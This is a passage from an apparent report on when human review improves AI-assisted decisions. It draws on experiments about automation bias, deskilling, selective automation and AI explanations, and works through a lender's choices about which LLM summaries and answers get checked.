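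It can be hard to tell automation bias from good sense. If the AI is right 99% of the time and an officer has no other information, she should believe it. She is biased only if she has read accounts that contradict the AI's summary and still sides with the summary. An officer who puts in less effort can end up accepting the same summary because she never opens the accounts and so doesn't see the contradiction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

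### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each received 44 job applications and were asked to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international numeracy test, so every decision had a right answer.

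Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate it was. The recruiters judged four applications alone, practised on eight with feedback, and then judged 32 in the main test. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time and effort on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also followed the AI's recommendations more often and assessed applications less accurately. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

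Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, is sceptical. By Collins's reading of the results, the share of correct interview decisions hardly differed between the groups:

| AI assistance | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Less accurate AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| More accurate AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The difference between the two AI groups was clearer on a measure that also used recruiters' stated confidence, but even there it was barely statistically significant. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording, as well as the AI's accuracy, may have influenced how recruiters behaved. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

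Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had always followed it. They scored 74% because they overruled it, making about 11 more harmful changes than helpful ones per 100 decisions, so "falling asleep" is an odd description of their problem. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes an effort always decides correctly, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that people try less hard when they have a better AI, but it gives little reason to think that trying harder would have helped.

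### Whether to choose a less accurate AI

If accuracy makes people careless, a firm might do better with a worse AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models when this could be true. In the model, the AI finds the firm's best option with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. A worker can also search, but her choice counts only when the AI fails, so she searches less as E rises.

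Suppose her choice is worth 80% as much to the firm as the best option. In the simplest version of the model, her chance of finding it is 1 − E, so the firm's expected payoff is

E + 0.8(1 − E)².

Without AI, the payoff is 0.80. A mediocre AI can lower it. If the AI succeeds 37.5% of the time, the payoff falls to 0.69 because the worker's lost effort outweighs the AI's contribution. The payoff returns to 0.80 only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, and it reaches 0.91 at 90%, even though the worker has almost stopped trying. Athey and colleagues also consider giving the worker the final say and biasing the AI towards options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

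The case for holding back accuracy is weak for a lender whose AI is already good. This calculation assumes that the AI either finds the best option or visibly fails, so it does not cover confident mistakes. Holding back accuracy may also fail to reduce the number of errors that escape. With an error rate (q) of 1% and no reviewer, 10 errors escape in 1,000 summaries. If the lender went back to an AI with q at 10% and its officers caught 90% of the errors, 10 would still escape, and the officers would have had to read all 1,000 summaries. Sentinel tasks keep people just as busy, but the firm knows where the extra errors are and can remove them.

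### Highlights, new interfaces and bonuses

Software can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful passages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's business researchers wrote two company summaries from ChatGPT drafts. One group received plain drafts. Another saw highlights on likely errors and a list of facts the draft left out. A third group saw both of these, plus highlights on text that was probably correct.

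People whose drafts had no markings missed 31% more errors than people with marked drafts on the first summary and 10% more on the second. They noticed 17% of the omissions, while people who saw only errors and omissions marked noticed 54%, and those who also saw correct text marked noticed 48%. Marking correct text made the work take 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second. Marking only errors and omissions did not add a statistically significant amount of time.

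People helped to produce the highlights, so the experiment shows what a good detector could do. A real detector may raise many false alarms when errors are rare, and reviewers may learn to ignore it. The highlights also taught people little. All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of what errors to look for. Their final texts were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's.

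A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an AI agent that searches the web. In the first, participants could read a log of the agent's steps and intervene at any time. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who mistook a wrong answer for a right one often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

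The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because an officer who feels sure is unlikely to ask a colleague to check.

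Paying people to think for themselves has had mixed results. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept an AI's answer or identify the image themselves. The standard group earned 6p for each correct answer. A flat-bonus group earned 3p, plus 3p if they had identified the image themselves. A targeted-bonus group earned 3p, plus 6p if they had identified the image themselves and the AI was unsure.

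| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Much of the independence in the flat-bonus group was fake, because people often chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance on images that people usually judge better than the AI, and accuracy on those images rose from 50% to 57%. But it also made the work more tiring, and people completed fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 15.4 correct images in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. The targeted bonus therefore suits work where an error does much more harm than a delay.

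### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs to know what a mistake looks like, and Bainbridge expected people who only monitor a machine to lose that knowledge. Recent experiments show that people do worse soon after they lose an AI's help. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group.

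How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

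These sessions were short, so they may show a drop in effort rather than a lasting loss of ability. They also tested whether people could do a task, not whether they could spot someone else's mistakes. A study of 52 novice software engineers comes closer to testing that skill. According to the summary in *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI help were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they used the AI passively, and they were not significantly faster.

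The best-known evidence from real work is a Polish study of experienced doctors. They detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of their performance did not fall significantly.

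A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Most of the doctors did only about 100 examinations with the AI, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Together, the two studies do not settle whether AI erodes this skill, and neither followed people through years of use.

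Some skills may not be worth keeping. Autor (2024) lists typesetting and spell-checking among the forms of expertise that once paid well but are now outdated or automated. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematics. They add that generative AI may have a different effect, because a calculator does only the arithmetic, whereas an LLM can do the reasoning too. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that only certain fundamental skills should be protected and that there is nothing wrong with relying on a pocket calculator.

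Whether losing a skill matters to a firm depends on what it still expects people to do. A lender that uses AI to summarize accounts can let its officers forget how to lay out a summary or calculate a profit margin by hand, but they still have to know how accounts can mislead if it wants them to catch the AI's mistakes. Margondai and colleagues report a similar split in aviation, where automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The lender could adapt Bainbridge's idea of regular manual work by having each officer write a few summaries a month from the accounts alone and then compare them with the AI's.

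## Whether a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A credit officer who is skilled, attentive and well paid for accuracy can still make a decision worse by overruling an AI that was right. The earlier cost calculations assumed that a check only removes errors. That assumption is reasonable when the officer compares a figure with the accounts, but less so when she judges whether a recommendation is sound.

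Suppose she corrects a share d of the AI's wrong recommendations but spoils a share f of its right ones. Her review makes the recommendations more accurate only if

f < qd/(1 − q).

Suppose an officer corrects 80% of wrong recommendations. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, she makes decisions more accurate as long as she wrongly changes less than 8.9% of the right ones. If only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to 0.8%. An officer who wrongly changes 2% of the right ones would reduce errors from 100 to 38 per 1,000 in the first case, but increase them from 10 to 22 in the second. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full article caught 74% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones. If those rates stayed the same regardless of how many answers were wrong, people would reject more right answers than wrong ones whenever less than about 11% of answers were wrong.

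### Which cases a person should decide

Selective automation prevents human reviewers from introducing errors into the AI's most reliable answers, but the firm has to decide which answers those are. Agarwal and colleagues derive a rule for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. If x is 0.81, the AI answers "true" and is right 81% of the time. If x is 0.24, it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.

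Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. A person should decide only where V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy. In the researchers' fact-checking experiment, it was higher when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. The table gives two cases inside that range and one on each side of it.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | AI alone is right | People are right, V(x) | Who should decide |
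|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | The AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | A person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | The AI |

A reviewer who perfectly combined the AI's probability with her own knowledge would never do worse than the AI, because she could always just give its answer. If everyone reasoned like this, automating a decision could save time but never improve accuracy. Real people sometimes do worse than the advice they are given, so automating a decision can sometimes make it more accurate.

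The rule needs a calibrated probability, which an LLM may not supply. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true and recorded the probability it gave to the word "true". They sorted the statements into 200 groups by this score and took the share of true statements in each group as x. A lender could do the same with old applications whose outcomes it knows. It could then show officers the AI's probability for some of those applications. V(x) is how often the officers decide correctly at each probability level.

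### The fact-checking experiment

The statements came from Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. Agarwal and colleagues recruited American adults online and paid them 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But as the table above shows, people were more accurate than the AI where its confidence was low and less accurate where it was high.

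The researchers used these results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be. In September 2024, they tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new people. The last column shows the average human time per statement, counting zero for statements that nobody looked at.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
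| People decide everything | One of three levels: probably false, uncertain or probably true | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

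People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's advice and more often with it. Even with the advice, people who decided every case were slightly less accurate than the AI would have been alone. Selective automation, in which people decided only some of the cases, was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as having people decide every case.

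Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This is unsurprising, since a fact-checker learns very little from "57% likely to be true". The three-level version did as well as exact probabilities, so a firm whose staff must decide every case may lose little by using a traffic-light display.

The predictions were close, but people without advice did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula combining each person's stated probability with the AI's could reach 75.3% accuracy. This was barely above selective automation, so collecting people's opinions on the confident cases would have improved accuracy very little.

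### Why people did worse than a confident AI

Participants trusted their own information too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how each person's answer depended on the AI's probability and on what the person had found out alone. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI's advice.

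People also put in less effort when they had advice, but this did less damage. Seeing the AI's probability cut the average time per statement by about 8%, and the share of statements for which people used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The quality of people's own information fell noticeably only for statements the AI rated as probably false, where the chance that this information pointed to the right answer dropped by 2.7 percentage points.

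In other experiments, people followed AI advice far too readily. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes made people with AI more cautious, but still much less cautious than people without it.

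The two sets of results are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw a probability instead of a plain answer and learned the truth after every statement, so they had reasons to question the AI and chances to learn when it was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which trusting the AI was always a mistake. A firm's staff may therefore overrule its AI on easy cases and follow it on hard ones, where following it does the most harm.

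### What happens when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024 but is now well out of date. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without rerunning the experiment. They kept their measured V(x) and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's on 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with the AI's probability | Selective automation | Cases best sent to people |
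|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the gain from selective automation over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (the researchers calculated these gains before rounding). The human share of cases falls less sharply because most of the cases Sol leaves to people lie near the edges of the range, where people are only slightly better than the AI.

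As AI accuracy improves, having a person decide every case goes from slightly better than the AI alone to clearly worse. With Sol and web search, having a person decide every case would add about 34 wrong answers per 1,000 compared with the AI alone. Sending people only the 139 least certain cases in each 1,000 would prevent about 4 errors. At 45 seconds a case, that is roughly 26 minutes of human time for each error prevented, compared with about 15 minutes for GPT-4o. By the reasoning in the section on the cost of checking, this limited review is worthwhile if an error takes more than 26 minutes to correct.

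These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities exactly as they did to GPT-4o's, which is doubtful when the AI is unsure. When GPT-4o gave a statement a probability of 0.5, people reached 62% accuracy partly because they could look it up. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, people who search the same web will probably do worse. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that people's accuracy is unlikely to depend on x alone when they and the AI draw on the same evidence. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be too high. But people who have learned how good a newer model is might overrule it less often, so 83.0% may be too low for an experienced team.

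The answer key also contained mistakes. When the researchers checked 50 random statements, they disagreed with the label on three and could not settle three more. Of 20 statements that Sol seemed to get wrong, 12 had incorrect or ambiguous labels. If that small sample is typical, Sol made clear mistakes on about 5% of all statements, rather than the 13.6% measured against the answer key.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this task. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the subjects, and every statement was either true or false. A credit officer has training, and her decision depends on more than whether each statement is true. The numbers 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to these participants, this task and this way of scoring mistakes, so a lender should not reuse them. It can still use the method, adapting it if approving a bad loan costs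 more than refusing a good one.

### Professionals and double-counted evidence

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on human-AI teams. Margondai and colleagues report that, in this literature, simply combining a person with an AI often gave worse results than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, since a combination can do better than the person but worse than the AI, as it did in the fact-checking experiment. Most of the pooled experiments predate current LLMs, and many used much simpler software. Real differences between the experiments accounted for 97.7% of the variation in their results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular firm's case.

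Professional training does not guarantee a better result. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists, co-authored by Alex Moehring, who also worked on the fact-checking experiment. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without.

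The radiologists and the fact-checkers made almost opposite mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compare how much weight each group gave to its own judgement and to the AI, where a weight of 1 means treating independent evidence as exactly as strong as it is. The radiologists gave their own judgement a sensible weight of 0.87 but gave the AI only 0.26. At that weight, an AI probability of 90% moves someone with no other evidence only to about 64%. The fact-checkers gave the AI a nearly correct 0.8 but gave their own information 1.6, so they treated information that justified 70% confidence as if it justified 80%. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to help. This is a guess from two studies of very different tasks, but if it is right, training for professionals should concentrate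 on when to believe the AI.

The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. The AI's opinion was often based on the same features of the scan that they were looking at, but they treated it as independent. An officer at the lender could make the same mistake. Suppose the odds that an application is fraudulent are 1 to 20, and a strange pattern of deposits multiplies those odds by ten, to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. If the AI flags the application because of those deposits, and the officer has noticed them too but treats the flag as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by ten again, reaches a probability of 83%, and refuses a borrower who is probably honest.

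If the AI had flagged different but equally strong evidence, such as an altered invoice, 83% would be correct. Neither piece of evidence alone would justify a refusal, but together they would. The value of adding a person therefore depends less on her skill than on how much she knows that the AI does not.

Amin and colleagues mathematically model people who double-count the information they share with an AI. When the person and the AI have mostly different information, the AI's advice helps, and the two together are more accurate than either alone until the AI becomes very good. When their information overlaps more, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and it helps only once the AI has improved. If the overlap is large enough, the advice is never worth giving, and the firm should let the person decide alone until the AI is accurate enough, then switch directly to the AI.

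In all three situations, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone, provided that people do not get better at using it. That condition matters because a person who could recognise and discount shared evidence would never make the decision worse. A firm can also reduce the overlap by training the AI on information the person lacks. Moehring points out that such an AI, even if slightly weaker, can sometimes produce a better team than the most accurate AI available.

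### What experts can add

In the fact-checking experiment, people's useful advantage was that they could search the web. This helped them most on obscure facts that GPT-4o could not recall, but giving the model web search largely removes the advantage. Experts have a more lasting advantage when they know things that are hard to put in a file, such as that lorries are sitting idle in the haulage company's yard, or that a patient looks exhausted, which a doctor may notice at the bedside.

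Experts can also use their training to notice when an AI has misread something they can both see. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. An LLM's explanations often relied on ambiguous skin features. The public tended to find these explanations convincing, but physicians were much more likely to resist explanations that conflicted with their clinical judgement. Even so, AI advice made the physicians more accurate overall. A physician who resists bad advice could still be less accurate on average than the AI.

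Tests can also understate what experts add if they don't let experts use their usual sources. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study in which a Microsoft-affiliated AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The study is good evidence that the AI could solve hard cases from a written record, but weak evidence about whether a specialist in a hospital would improve the AI's diagnoses.

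Experts may help most by knowing which cases to handle themselves. Gérard Cachon, whose work on reviewers' pay was described in the previous section, argues that this skill is separate from reviewing or repairing an AI's output. A radiologist who knows which diseases an AI reads badly can concentrate on those and leave the rest to the AI. At the lender, an officer might learn that the LLM handles hauliers' accounts well but misreads those of seasonal businesses. The LLM's stated confidence may not reveal this difference, because it could be just as high for a ski shop as for a haulier.

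### When the AI explains its recommendation

Several experiments suggest that explaining an AI's recommendations to people makes them agree with the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 people, including 72 experts, screened 48 real applications to a health competition, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. The screeners sometimes worked alone and sometimes saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the application, with or without a written explanation. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's.

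| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. When GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. For factual criteria, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype, explanations made no significant difference. A screener can look for a prototype in the application but has no similar way to check the AI's claim that an idea lacks promise.

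Agreement with the AI is desirable if the AI is right, so the effect on decision quality matters more. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that screeners made better decisions with AI advice than without it, but that explanations brought no further improvement. According to the newest version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, explanations led screeners to reject substantially more applications that an independent expert panel would have passed. Screeners seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the application. The short time limit probably encouraged this, and a loan officer with an hour for each application might behave differently.

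The skin study found a similar effect among the public. When the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone reduced people's accuracy by 14.6%, and a diagnosis with an explanation reduced it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, explanations helped. For physicians, the diagnosis alone improved accuracy by 25.8% and the diagnosis with an explanation improved it by 17.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. But explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

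Lane and colleagues found no such difference between experts and non-experts. This may be because a doctor can check an explanation against the photograph, while even an expert in health projects has little with which to check a prediction about which idea will succeed.

Some early claims about how AI explanations affect people's judgment were too strong. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they dropped the phrase, reported that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single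 kind works for every task.

An explanation is more likely to help if checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by studying its explanation or by reading the passage themselves. Both took equal effort, so people accepted the answer without checking. By this reasoning, showing a loan officer the relevant line of the accounts should help, as showing people the relevant paragraphs did in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Four paragraphs on why the borrower is a good risk probably would not help.

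Explanations can also lead people to overrule an AI for poor reasons. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 points more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than other people's. How often the lender's officers overrule the AI would therefore be a poor measure of whether they are improving its decisions.

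Another option is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) proposed this after earlier studies found that explanations did little to reduce over-reliance. The lender could ask an officer to record her own view before its software shows her the recommendation. This would take more time, and the fact-checking experiment suggests limiting it to cases where she is likely to know something useful.

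### Judgement calls with no right answer

Some of the most important choices in a business decision have no verifiably correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make such choices themselves. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, a dataset and an AI agent to help analyse it. The practitioners had to recommend whether to adopt or drop a policy.

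For each of four choices about the analysis, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin tosses alone predicted 82% of their final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

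Most participants did not seem to notice how much they had deferred. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent did not make anyone less accurate. But if three officers use the same LLM, a credit committee may treat their recommendations as independent when they mostly reflect the LLM's opinion.

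### Inconsistency as an argument for automation

Officers who judge independently often disagree with one another, which is an argument for automation. Suppose two officers separately decide whether each application breaks the lender's policy, and they disagree on 20% of them. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%, and it is higher if they are sometimes both wrong. The lender can calculate this minimum without knowing which officer was right. If the AI's error rate on the same question is 5%, the officers are less accurate on average than the AI. An officer who changes her mind when she sees the same application a month later provides similar evidence, because one of her two decisions must be wrong.

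The argument applies only to questions that have a right answer. Two officers who disagree about whether a business will flourish may each have a reasonable view, and forcing them to agree would hide real uncertainty. Disagreement can also be useful. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately and discuss it if they disagree. If three officers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time but takes three times the work.

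An AI is not automatically consistent either. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can assess the same application differently when it is run again. Even a consistent AI may always be wrong about a certain kind of borrower. If it treats every quiet winter as a sign of decline, it will turn down every seaside hotel, while inconsistent officers would have lent to some of them. The AI's mistake does more damage while it lasts, but consistent errors are easier to find and fix.

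## How firms decide which outputs a person reviews

Few firms will run an experiment to find out which cases their staff handle better than an AI. The consulting firms BCG and Deloitte suggest simpler rules, based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether the firm can undo it, and the AI's confidence in its output. Volume also matters, since a lender that can check 1,000 loan summaries a month may not be able to check 20,000 answers to customers.

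### Reversibility, stakes, confidence and volume

Reversibility mainly determines when a check has to happen. Deloitte borrows Amazon's distinction between one-way doors, which are decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, and two-way doors, which are decisions a firm can make quickly because it can reverse them. The lender can't easily recover a loan after paying it out, so the check has to come before payment. If its chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a branch, correcting the error the next morning works nearly as well as checking the answer beforehand.

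Some decisions are harder to reverse than they look. A company that a lender wrongly turns down can apply again, but it will probably borrow elsewhere, and the lender will never learn that it would have repaid. Wrong approvals, by contrast, eventually show up as missed payments. An audit should therefore include refusals, because a lender that audits only its bad loans may decide that its AI is too lenient when it is actually too strict.

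A firm can also make a decision easier to reverse. If the lender holds every payment for 24 hours, it can audit the day's approvals in time to stop a mistaken payment.

BCG suggests that an AI could rate its own confidence, with less certain outputs getting more human review. It also recommends more review for riskier decisions, and the two rules can conflict. Suppose an LLM is 99% confident about a loan that could lose £200,000 and 80% confident about opening hours, where a mistake costs £20. If its confidence is calibrated, the expected loss is £2,000 on the loan and £4 on the opening hours, so the reviewer should check the loan even though the LLM is more confident about it.

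When a firm produces many outputs, reviewing them all is expensive, but a sample is more useful. If an auditor checks 400 of 20,000 chatbot answers and finds 8 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. A firm that produces only 40 outputs a month would learn much less from a sample and might as well review them all.

A simple random sample can still miss a problem in a small group. If 2,000 of the 20,000 questions are about fees, a sample of 400 will include only about 40 of them. If the chatbot gets 5% of fee questions wrong, there is a 13% chance that none of those 40 answers is wrong. Reviewing 200 answers about fees and 200 about everything else takes the same amount of work and makes such a miss almost impossible.

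### Rules for the lender

The table applies these rules to five of the lender's outputs. The boundary between large and small loans is up to the lender.

| Output | What a mistake could do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a large new loan | Cause a loss that the lender cannot reverse | An officer checks every summary before the decision |
| Summary for renewing a small overdraft | Cause a modest loss, which the lender can limit by cutting the overdraft later | The AI settles confident cases, an officer takes the rest, and an auditor samples the confident ones |
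| Answer about an early-repayment fee | Lead a customer to repay a loan because of a wrong figure | Software copies the fee from the lender's records, a person answers if it finds none, and an auditor takes a large sample |
| Answer about opening hours | Waste a customer's journey | An auditor takes a small sample |
| Reply to a customer who cannot repay | Push a struggling business into a bad decision | A person writes the reply |

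Suppose 200 of the month's 1,000 summaries are for large loans, which officers review, and 800 are for small renewals. The AI passes 120 of the renewals to an officer and settles the other 680. Suppose also that 10% of the summaries officers see are flawed, compared with 1% of those the AI settles. With the checking times from the section on costs, officers spend about 66 hours on their 320 summaries, and a thorough audit of 50 of the 680 takes 19 hours. Giving all 1,000 summaries the check that officers use would take 205 hours.

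The rules save 120 hours, but about six more errors go uncaught, all of them on small overdrafts. That saves roughly 19 hours per extra error, so the rules are worthwhile if correcting such an error takes less time than that. If the AI's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and 5% of the 680 are flawed, about 31 more errors go uncaught and the saving falls to 4 hours per extra error. The lender would discover this through the audit of confident cases, so the audit is essential.

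Firms also need to revisit how they divide work between AI and people. Deloitte describes how the software company Atlassian regularly reconsiders which routine tasks AI should handle and where people should step in. Liberty Mutual, an insurer, lets claims adjusters explore scenarios with AI and override its suggestions. Deloitte gives no measured results for either firm, so these examples don't show that the approach works.

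BCG recommends checking whether reviewers are paying attention by comparing the share of outputs they reject with the error rate from earlier tests. If tests suggest that 20% of answers are wrong but reviewers flag only 5%, there is probably a problem. Matching rates, however, don't prove that reviewers are catching the errors. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 50 of them but also reject 50 sound ones, their 10% rejection rate matches the tested error rate even though they missed half the errors. Planting known errors among the outputs, which BCG also recommends, would reveal this.

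BCG's most practical advice may be to include review time in the business case from the start. Firms often adopt AI to save time and then hold managers to targets that assume very little checking. Reviewers hurry because taking as long as the work requires makes them look slow. If a project is worth doing only when nobody reads the output carefully, it probably should not go ahead in that form.

### What executives and workers say

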